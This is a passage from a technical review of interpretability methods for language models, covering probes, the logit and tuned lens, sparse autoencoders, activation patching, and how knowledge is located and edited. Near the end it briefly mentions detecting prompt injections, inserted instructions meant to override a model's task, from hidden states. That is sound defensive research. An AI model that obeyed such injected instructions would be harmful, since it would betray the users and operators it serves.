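This suggests that the model had retrieved answers it didn't produce. But some of the answers may have come from the probe's training. Bronzini and colleagues trained the probe on the shorter form "Denmark:krone = Mexico:" and tested it on full sentences made from the same pairs. The probe could have learned that "Mexico" goes with "peso" whenever the topic is currency, and then it would have needed only the country and the topic from the state to get the answer. They checked that the probe failed on scrambled states and that it didn't find unrelated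 concepts, but neither check rules this out. To do that, they would have to test the probe on pairs that weren't in its training data.

Their results also can't show where the model retrieved the answer, because they merged the layers before the probe read them.

### How much do the layers overlap?

Bronzini and colleagues merged the layers because neighbouring ones looked redundant. In the second half of Llama 3.1, the states of adjacent layers had a correlation of about 0.9. In OLMo-2, a few shared patterns accounted for most of the content of the 33 states from layer 32 to layer 64. The largest accounted for 65%, the second for 17% and the third for 7%.

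These figures don't show that the layers hold the same readable information. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance in one layer unexplained by the other. Rep2Text seemed to extract only a tiny fraction of what a state can hold, so even a small difference between two layers could matter. The formula for the shared patterns also doesn't subtract the average state, so anything that is the same for every text counts as overlap, even though it doesn't help identify the input text.

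Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, compared the layers in more detail. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds a state x as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, from a long list. In their version, the strengths of the features are

f = ReLU(TopK(W × x − b))

W is a learned matrix and b a learned vector. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative values to zero. Lawson and colleagues used k = 32 in most of their experiments. Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, which makes it hard to match features across layers. Lawson and colleagues trained one SAE on the states from all layers, so feature 500, for example, is the same direction in every layer.

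They subtracted each layer's average state before comparing adjacent layers, and still found the layers fairly similar, especially in larger models. They therefore expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. Over 10 million tokens, most features were active at several layers, but for any single token, a feature was usually active at only one.

They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over the layers. Suppose a feature is active only at layer 5 for half of the tokens and at layer 15 for the other half. The variance of the layer number is then 25 across tokens but 0 within each token. In the models they tested, the variance of a single feature across tokens was 54 to 88% of the variance across all features and tokens. The variance of a single feature within one token was only about 1 to 10% of that feature's variance across tokens.

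A feature can switch off without its information disappearing, so this pattern doesn't necessarily mean that information moves from layer to layer and that each layer holds different parts. A small change in the state may push the feature from 32nd to 33rd place, or the next layer may represent the same content in a slightly different direction. Lawson and colleagues tested the second possibility with the tuned lens, which applies a learned linear transformation to make each layer's states more like those of the last layer. Features were then active at somewhat more layers for each token, but the overall pattern was similar.

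Their SAE also cannot detect information that a decoder could get only by combining layers, because it receives one state at a time. In the XOR example, it could find features for a and a XOR b, but not for b. Lawson and colleagues first tried joining the states of all layers into one vector, which might have captured such cases. They stopped because a single set of features would then describe all the layers at once, without showing at which layer each feature was active.

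### Content that lasts for one layer

Some differences between layers come from content that one layer adds and the next partly cancels. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the vectors that each layer adds to the residual stream. If layers only added new content or reinforced old content, the cosine similarity between these vectors should be zero or positive. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, it averaged about −0.2 for adjacent layers. Layers further apart didn't show this pattern, and neither did GPT-2 or the Phi models.

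If the two vectors are equally long, a value of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first. The states can still be highly similar, because one addition changes the residual stream only a little.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer responds to the one before it by scaling the vector c that the earlier layer adds. They replaced c with (1 + α) × c in the state passed to the next layer, for α from −1 to 1. The cancellation grew almost in proportion to the size of the addition. When they removed the addition entirely (α = −1), the next layer in some cases added part of it back.

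Where cancellation occurred, the next layer cancelled some of the strongest components of the addition almost completely and strengthened the others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several possible interpretations and the next layer, with more context, removes the wrong ones. For "202" at the end of "1,808,202", the possible interpretations might be "hundred", "thousand" and "million". They did not test this explanation directly.

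If it is right, a decoder may read something from layer 10 that the model discards at layer 11. In progressive inclusion, this content would look like distributed information because only layer 10 would contain it. Some of it could be false, such as a wrong interpretation of a word, and a decoder that relied on it would make mistakes.

### Does the model use what a decoder can read?

A decoder shows what information can be recovered from a state. To find out whether the model relies on that information, researchers have to change the state and see what happens to the output.

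The most common method is activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on two texts, copies a state from one run into the same place in the other, and lets the model finish. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used a version called causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", their example model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" reduces it to 0.001. They then restore the original output of a few layers at one position and measure how much of the probability returns:

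tracing effect = (p(patched) − p(noisy)) / (p(original) − p(noisy))

If patching raised the probability to 0.5, for example, the effect would be 0.499 / 0.922 = 0.54.

Like reconstruction, patching gives a trivial result at layer 0, because restoring a token's embedding restores all the information the model can get from that token. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), which studies how a model's "yes" or "no" affects its later answers, reports that patching the first token of the answer had the full effect at the embedding. The effect fell in deeper layers because later positions had already read the answer from earlier layers. The token's state may still contain the answer in the deeper layers, but changing it there has little effect.

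*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compares what is readable with what affects behaviour in AI agents that must choose between asking the user and acting. A probe predicted the choice much better than chance at layer 0, because the content of the prompt is readable from the start. Altering the states along the probe's direction changed the agent's choice at some layers, but had no effect at one or more layers in Qwen.

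Patching replaces a whole state, so it doesn't show which of the state's contents mattered. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced a method that removes one property at a time. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's states. They removed the directions the classifier used, trained a new one on what was left, and repeated this until no linear classifier could predict the property. They then let the model continue from the altered states. If its predictions of missing words got worse, the model had been using the property, or something that overlaps with it. To check that the damage was specific to the directions they had removed, they also tried removing the same number of random directions. They found no correlation between how well a probe could predict a property and how much the model relied on it.

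*Written Once, Read Differently* gives a formula for removing a single direction u, a vector of length 1:

new h = h − ((h · u) − m) × u

Here h · u is the amount of u in the state, and m is its average over many texts. If h is (3, 4), u is (1, 0) and m is 1, the new state is (1, 4). Using the average instead of zero keeps the state closer to those the model normally computes. The researchers also checked whether the change harmed the model's general performance, since a direction may represent more than one property.

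Removing a direction affects only what a linear classifier can find. If a layer stored b as the XOR of two numbers, a linear classifier would find nothing to remove, but a later layer could still compute b.

### Joining the layers of two runs

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) combined patching with something similar to progressive inclusion to study what a model's states reveal about the paragraph it will write next. In one experiment, they asked a 42-layer model for a paragraph about cleaning a house, followed by one about either a kidney disease or monster trucks. They recorded the states of all layers at the break between the paragraphs.

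They then joined layers 1 to K from the run about the kidney disease with layers K + 1 to 42 from the run about monster trucks, and vice versa. They inserted the mixed states into a copy of the model with an otherwise empty prompt, had it generate text, and measured how similar the text was to each topic. They repeated this for every K to find the layers at which the topic switches.

Mixing in layers 0 to 25 changed the similarity by less than 0.05. Layers 25 to 35 had the strongest effect, at 0.15 to 0.25. The output layer produced another jump of about 0.1, which Pochinkov and colleagues attribute to its direct influence on the first word.

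The next paragraph isn't part of the input, so it is a better place to look for synthesis than the input text. But the topic is in the prompt, so attention may only have brought "monster trucks" to the paragraph break. The early layers may also have contributed, even though their effect was weak. The states from layers 25 to 35 include everything the earlier layers added in the same run, so replacing only the early states leaves the early layers' contribution to the deeper states in place. The experiment shows which layers the new text drew on, not which layers first produced the information.

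The mixed states are also unusual because the state at layer K + 1 was not computed from the state at layer K. Pochinkov and colleagues do not establish how much the information they found guides the model when it generates text normally.

### Does finding a fact show where to change it?

Hase and colleagues tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact shows where to change it. They used 652 facts stored in the weights of GPT-J, a 28-layer model, during training, not words from an input text. For each fact, they used causal tracing to find the feed-forward layers where its effect was strongest. They then used a method called ROME to edit the weights of one layer at a time so that the model would give a false answer.

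They scored the edits by how far the probability of the false answer rose, as a share of the greatest possible rise. If it went from 0.01 to 0.90, the score would be 0.89 / 0.99 = 0.90. The tracing results hardly predicted success at all:

| What a statistical model used to predict success | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|
| Edited layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

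At layer 6, where such edits are usually made, they were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect at that layer (correlation −0.13).

ROME edits scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, yet tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points.

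Many layers may be able to store a fact, even if only some of them do. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. The success or failure of an edit at layer 6 therefore doesn't show whether the fact was stored there.

Later studies have found closer links between tracing and editing in some cases. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the two in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between them across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits worked better in layers with a stronger tracing effect.

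These results don't necessarily contradict those of Hase and colleagues, who compared tracing and editing separately for each fact. Two curves averaged over many facts can have the same shape even if tracing can't predict the best layer to edit for any particular fact.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that the choice of method matters more. Some methods find components that only put a fact into the form an answer needs, and a model may still be able to give the fact in another form after those components are edited. Edits to the components that supply the fact were more robust.

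Tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact, depending on the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower with three prompts and got layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in".

More complex knowledge may not be located in a single layer. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules that a model can express as a formula, a description or a specific example. In GPT-J, the effects for formulas and descriptions peaked in layers 2 to 4, and those for examples in layers 13 to 15. The researchers therefore edited the two groups of layers separately.

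Testing a weak version of an intervention may be the best way to predict where the full version will work. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) tried to predict the effect of changing a model's states along a chosen direction at a chosen layer. Knowing where the information was located helped little, while the model's response to a weak version of the same change predicted the effect much better.

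## How does reconstruction differ from probing and the logit lens?

Probes and the logit lens read the same hidden states as a reconstruction decoder, but they extract different things from them. Suppose a model with 32 layers reads "The nurse called a doctor at noon", and a researcher takes the state at "doctor" after layer 16. With invented results, the methods might return:

| Method | Result for the state at "doctor" |
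|---|---|
| Probe for part of speech | Noun |
| Probe for topic | Medicine |
| Logit lens | "for", as the most likely next token |
| Reconstruction | "The nurse called a doctor" |

All four results can be correct. None of the methods can recover "at noon", because attention doesn't use later words. The lens might return "at", but only as a prediction of the next word.

The three methods' results differ most when many texts lead to the same prediction. In the test by Nikolaou and colleagues, 10,000 different texts ended in "over the lazy" and all led to "dog". For every text, the logit lens at the last layer would return "dog" and an accurate part-of-speech probe at "lazy" would return "adjective", while a perfect reconstruction decoder would return the full text.

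### Linear probes

A linear probe gives each possible label a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state h. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

p(label) = softmax(W × h + b)

The softmax function takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total of the exponentials, so the results add up to 1. W has a row of weights for each label, and b has one extra number for each label. The researcher fits both using states with known labels. For 45 parts of speech and states of 4,096 numbers, the probe has only 184,365 parameters.

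A linear probe separates labels using a weighted sum of activations, so it can't find a property stored as an XOR of two features. A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason, by memorising words (which control tasks are meant to detect) or by using a feature that often occurs with the property. For example, a probe for medical topics that relies on the word "doctor" would miss a text about vaccines that doesn't contain it.

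A researcher has to choose a probe's labels in advance, and the probe always returns one of them. A part-of-speech probe, for example, will never reveal that the hidden state also contains a patient's name. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, point out that choosing labels in advance is impractical when there are very many categories or when nobody knows all of them.

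A linear probe whose labels are tokens is a simple reconstruction decoder for one position. Feucht and colleagues used such probes to look for current and previous tokens. With Llama-3's full vocabulary, a probe like this has about 525 million weights per layer.

### The logit lens

The final state at "doctor" is the state after layer 16 plus everything that layers 17 to 32 add to it. The model computes its prediction as

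p = softmax(U × Norm(h(16) + outputs of layers 17 to 32))

where Norm is the last normalisation step and U is the output matrix, which has a row for each token. The logit lens leaves out the later layers:

logit lens = softmax(U × Norm(h(16)))

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT*, using a 48-layer version of GPT-2. The method needs no training. In one test, the input ended mid-word, at "We train GPT-3, an aut". Some layers favoured "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor", before the prediction settled on "oregressive". In most cases, the range of likely predictions had narrowed drastically by the middle layers.

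The lens assumes that a middle layer represents tokens in the same directions as the last layer. In the post, nostalgebraist argues that this is plausible because layers add to the state instead of replacing it, and because training usually favours small weights, which encourages gradual changes. But a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same predictions. The lens would then return nonsense at every layer except the last, although no information had disappeared.

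*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that the logit lens fails on some real models. For one text, it returned nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, it often returned the input token in more than half of the layers. In our example, it would return "doctor" at the position of "doctor". The lens alone can't show whether the model predicts that the word will be repeated or the state still resembles the word's embedding.

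The logit lens also gives some tokens too much probability across all texts. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many texts, once for the lens and once for the model's final output. They then compared the two averages using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of extra bits of surprise from using one set of probabilities in place of another. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the difference was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

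### The tuned lens

Part of this bias comes from treating the later layers as if they added nothing. Suppose, ignoring normalisation, that a state has just two numbers, the scores for "at" and "and". At layer 16 the state is (2, 1), so the logit lens returns "at". If the later layers add (0, 2) to every state, the final state is (2, 3), and the model predicts "and".

The tuned lens corrects for such changes with a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

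tuned lens = softmax(U × Norm(A × h(16) + b))

In the example, b = (0, 2) would fix the error. If the later layers swapped the two numbers instead, A could swap them too.

Belrose and colleagues trained A and b to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final ones, which requires text but no labels. For a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, each layer's lens has about 16.8 million weights. This is far fewer than a probe for the whole vocabulary would have, because the lens reuses the model's output matrix. In the models they tested, the tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better.

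They also checked whether the lens relies on the same parts of the state as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, they found the directions that most affected the lens's output and erased them one at a time. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. However, the model's output changed slightly even when they erased directions that hardly affected the lens.

A weakness of the tuned lens is that its matrix can perform some of the computation that the model does in later layers. If the state contains "capital" and "Germany", the matrix might turn them into "Berlin" before the model does. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) cites an observation by the developers of the Jacobian lens that tuned lenses can "skip ahead" past intermediate representations. The Jacobian lens avoids this training and measures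 how small changes to a state affect the output on average.

The correction doesn't always help, either. *LatentLens* (2026) applied the logit lens and the tuned lens to states that language models compute from parts of an image. The tuned lens made 1.8 percentage points more of the states interpretable than the logit lens did for one pair of models, but it did worse for the other three pairs. A lens trained to match the model's final prediction may not be good at describing what a position contains.

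| Method | Target | Training | Access | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A chosen property | Labelled states for each property and layer | Hidden states | Misses what a weighted sum can't separate, or memorises |
| Logit lens | The next token | None | Hidden states and output step | Layers may represent tokens differently |
| Tuned lens | The model's final prediction | Unlabelled text, for each layer | Hidden states, output step and final predictions | The learned map may do later layers' work |
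| Reconstruction by search | The input text | None | Hidden states and the model's weights | The search may stop at the wrong text |
| Reconstruction by a trained decoder | The input text | Many texts with their states | Hidden states, and a way to run texts through the model | The decoder may guess, or need more training |

### Why the curves differ with depth

In a next-token model, the state at "doctor" starts as an embedding of that word and has to become a prediction of the next one. The logit lens's output therefore gets closer to the model's final prediction in later layers, while the input token, here "doctor", usually becomes harder to recover from the state, as Voita and colleagues found.

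At first, nostalgebraist thought that GPT-2 discarded its input almost immediately. From the first layer on, the lens's probabilities were closer to the final prediction than to the input token, and the top guess was almost never the input token. After readers questioned this comparison, nostalgebraist also plotted the input token's rank in the lens's output. The token often ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, well above the middle of the list.

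One input contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and ended by repeating "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" as the next word, but the lens ranked it low until the last few layers. But at the position of the first "plasma", the lens kept ranking the word unusually high for an input token. The model must have kept enough information about the word there to copy it later, even though the lens's top-ranked tokens didn't show it.

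A comment below the post suggested training a linear map from each layer's states back to the input, to see whether accuracy rises or falls with depth. This would be single-layer reconstruction with a linear decoder. The commenter also asked whether the model stores the input indirectly, through its guess about what comes next, or in directions that matter little to the output. The logit lens can't distinguish these possibilities because it only measures how well a state matches the output matrix.

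Unlike GPT-2, BERT learned to fill in masked words, so its output step predicts the token at the same position. Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, applied this step to every layer of BERT and related models, using sentences with no masked words. In most of the models, it returned over 80% of the input tokens from the hidden layers, although it was trained only on last-layer states. Applying the output step to hidden layers can therefore reconstruct most of BERT's input, even though the same kind of method seemed to show that GPT-2 discards its input.

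The exceptions were layer 0 and the larger model BERT-large. Layer 0 scored low even though its embeddings identify every token, so a low score can be misleading. For "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements", the output step got "bittersweet" and "lyrical" right at layer 0 but "it", "and" and "of" wrong. It got the whole sentence right at layers 8 and 9, then turned "bittersweet" into "sadseet" at layer 12.

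Kao and colleagues conclude that most layers change the input only a little. To test this, they repeated layers without retraining. ALBERT-large, a relative of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer, still returned about 80% of the tokens when they extended it to 50 layers. The residual stream could help explain this, but BERT-large has one too and did much worse, especially in its early layers. They did not have a full explanation.

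In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the states from each layer as embeddings for 32 tasks, such as classifying texts or sorting them into groups. In nearly every task, some middle layer did better than the last one, by 2 to 16% on average. They suggest that middle layers drop unhelpful detail, while the last layer is too specialised in predicting tokens. The best layer for sorting texts may therefore be a poor one for recovering their exact words.

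They also measured how evenly a text's states spread over different directions. If λ(i) is the share of the total variation along direction i, one version of their measure is

entropy = −sum of λ(i) × log₂ λ(i)

In Pythia, a next-token model, this entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers, but in BERT it stayed high. A model that predicts the next part of an image showed a similar drop, while vision models with other training goals behaved differently. Skean and colleagues conclude that the training goal matters more than whether the input is text or images.

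The entropy could drop this way even if the middle layers still held the text. If four directions each account for a quarter of the variation, the entropy is 2 bits. If a layer stretches the states along one direction until it accounts for 97% of the variation, and the others account for 1% each, the entropy falls to 0.24 bits. But dividing by the right number along that direction would restore the states exactly. Belrose and colleagues found two such large directions in Pythia-12B, which appeared at layer 4 and dominated the variation in later states.

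### Reading more than one token

A lens shows a single next token, but a language model can also describe a hidden state at greater length. Patchscopes does this with activation patching, which inserts a hidden state from one text into a run on a different prompt. The prompt might give short descriptions of a few people and places and end with a placeholder "x". The state from the first text replaces the one at "x", and the model then generates a description of the inserted state. The logit lens is a special case in which the researcher inserts the state at the last layer, so only the output step remains.

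Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied this to "Alexander the Great". Early layers produced descriptions of Great Britain and then the Great Depression, because the state at "Great" did not yet contain enough of the name. Later layers produced descriptions of Alexander. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) found that a 40-layer model usually identified people and places in its first 20 layers.

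Patchscopes can also predict the model's next token. With a prompt that repeats each of several random tokens, it did this better than the logit lens and a version of the tuned lens in four models, from layer 10 onwards. It was also clearly better than probes on six of twelve tasks about facts and common sense, and about equally good on five others. But the comparison with probes favored Patchscopes, because Hussein and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first 20 outputs, for any layer at which they inserted the state.

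As with other decoders that write text, some of the description may come from the model's own knowledge. For example, if the researcher inserts the state for "Spain" and asks for the largest city, the model may answer "Madrid" even if the state doesn't contain that information. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that the new prompt prevents the rest of the original text from affecting the answer. Rep2Text works in a similar way but recovers the input text instead of describing it.

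Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tried to read several upcoming tokens from one state. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", for example, a single state might reveal "New", "York" and "City". They tested GPT-J, which has 28 layers, on 1,000 examples where it had predicted the next token correctly. The table shows the percentage of tokens each method got right at its best layer:

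| Method | Next token | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State inserted into a learned prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| State inserted into a fixed prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Linear map to a future state | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |

For tokens beyond the next one, the learned prompt worked best on states from the middle layers. It was more than twice as accurate as a baseline that used only common word pairs.

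The prompts had an advantage over the linear maps, though. When predicting "York", the model already had "New" in its context, while the linear maps had only the state. The figures for the prompts therefore don't measure how much the state alone contains about later tokens. The extra context may also explain why the fixed prompt did better on the fourth token than on the second, while the linear maps did worse.

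### Using several methods on the same states

Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, applied three methods to models that process both text and speech. The models learned from sequences that switch between written words and units of sound, but had no training in transcribing speech. The researchers tried to read the spoken word as text from the models' states at the sound units.

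Besides the logit lens and linear probes, they used the latent lens from *LatentLens*. It averages each word's states over many written texts, then finds the word whose average is most similar to the state being examined. The table shows how often each method found the right word for a model based on Llama-3.2-3B. A word counted as found if it was among the top ten candidates at any layer and any position within the spoken word.

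| Method | Current word, test sentences | Current word, natural speech | Next word, test sentences | Next word, natural speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61.9% | 71.7% | 23.9% | 27.1% |
| Latent lens | 68.1% | 40.3% | 41.2% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 87.7% | 89.4% | 30.6% | 57.4% |

All three methods found the current word more often than the next one, and much more often than other words of similar frequency. But the latent lens did better than the logit lens on the short test sentences and worse on natural speech. The lists of candidate words also differed, since the logit lens covers the whole vocabulary while the probe covers the 10,000 most common tokens plus the test words. The table therefore doesn't show which method is best in general.

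Each method received one layer at a time, and the scores combine the results from all layers. This differs from progressive inclusion because no method could combine partial information from different layers. Adding a layer can't lower a score, since it only gives the method another chance to find a word. When Sternberg and colleagues scored each layer separately, all three methods found the most words in the middle layers and fewer towards the output. Near the output, the model has to return to units of sound, so the logit lens again gives them most of the probability.

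Some errors may reflect the audio the model had processed so far. Partway through "white", the logit lens returned "why", and for "Pakistan" it began with "pack". For "lime", it sometimes returned "line". A reconstruction score would count these as decoder mistakes, although the state may have represented the wrong word at that point.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, compared how much different kinds of readings retain. They showed three vision-language models images of simple objects and asked questions such as "Is there a gray sphere in the image?" They then trained linear probes to predict details of the image. Some probes received a full hidden state. Others received only the scores that the tuned lens or the model's output step gave to certain tokens. These are some of the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

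| Input to the probe | Accuracy for the object's colour | Average error in the number of other objects |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.12 | 2.00 |
| Hidden state at the best layer | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Tuned-lens scores for "yes" and "no" at all layers | 0.62 | 1.13 |
| Final scores for "yes" and "no" | 0.14 | 1.78 |
| Final scores for as many tokens as the tuned-lens row has numbers | 0.85 | 1.27 |

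The colour results are partly inflated because many questions named the colour. The number of other objects is a better test, since no question mentioned it. The final scores for "yes" and "no" revealed little about this number, but the scores for a few dozen other tokens revealed much more. Hidden states from intermediate layers were the most informative, though those from the last layer were usually almost as good.

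The logit lens seems to discard so much mostly because people look only at the top token. Nazir and colleagues showed that the full list of final probabilities contains the same information as the last-token state. The same equations apply to a middle layer's logit-lens probabilities, which normally determine that layer's state up to normalisation. Fedzechkina and colleagues' probes recovered some details above the baseline from just the 20 highest scores, the number that many commercial services provide.

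Reading more layers doesn't necessarily make up for keeping only a few numbers from each. Belrose and colleagues used tuned-lens probabilities from all layers to detect prompt injections, which are inserted instructions meant to override the original task. This worked almost perfectly on five of nine tasks, but a method that read the full state at one middle layer did equally well on those five. On a sixth task, the single-layer method had an AUROC of 1.00, compared with at most 0.74 for the tuned lens. On a seventh, the tuned lens did better, with 0.81 compared with 0.57.

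### Choosing a method and reading disagreements

The logit lens is well suited to studying how a prediction develops, for example at which layer the top prediction stops changing. A probe is better for testing one property that researchers can label, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Reconstruction shows what someone who intercepts a model's hidden states could learn about the input, and it can reveal content that researchers didn't think to look for.

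When two methods disagree, a success is usually stronger evidence than a failure, provided that it survives the controls for guessing and memorisation. If a probe finds "doctor" at layer 25 and the logit lens doesn't, the layer most likely still encodes the word, but no longer in a form that produces a high output score.

If a probe detects a property that a reconstruction lacks, the problem is probably the decoder. For example, when the decoder in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* stopped conveying the patient's sex, a probe would have been a simple way to test whether it was still easy to read from the activations.

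The opposite result, where a trained decoder writes a birth month that a probe can't find, calls for more caution. The decoder may have guessed the month from a famous name, or the probe may be too simple to read it. Repeating the test with invented people would distinguish between these explanations.

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they have different weaknesses. A probe and a decoder trained on the same texts can rely on the same coincidence, such as a name that always appears with one city. The logit lens isn't trained, so it can't pick up that coincidence from the probe's data. But as Sternberg and colleagues point out, even agreement between all three of their methods doesn't show that the model uses the information.

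Pettyjohn and colleagues tested this last step on a large scale. They trained 482 lenses on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, covering the residual stream and the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps throughout the model. They then studied prompt injections, toxic text and questions that require two facts. Intervening where a behaviour was most visible didn't necessarily change it most. The most effective interventions were outside the attention heads that earlier lens studies had examined.
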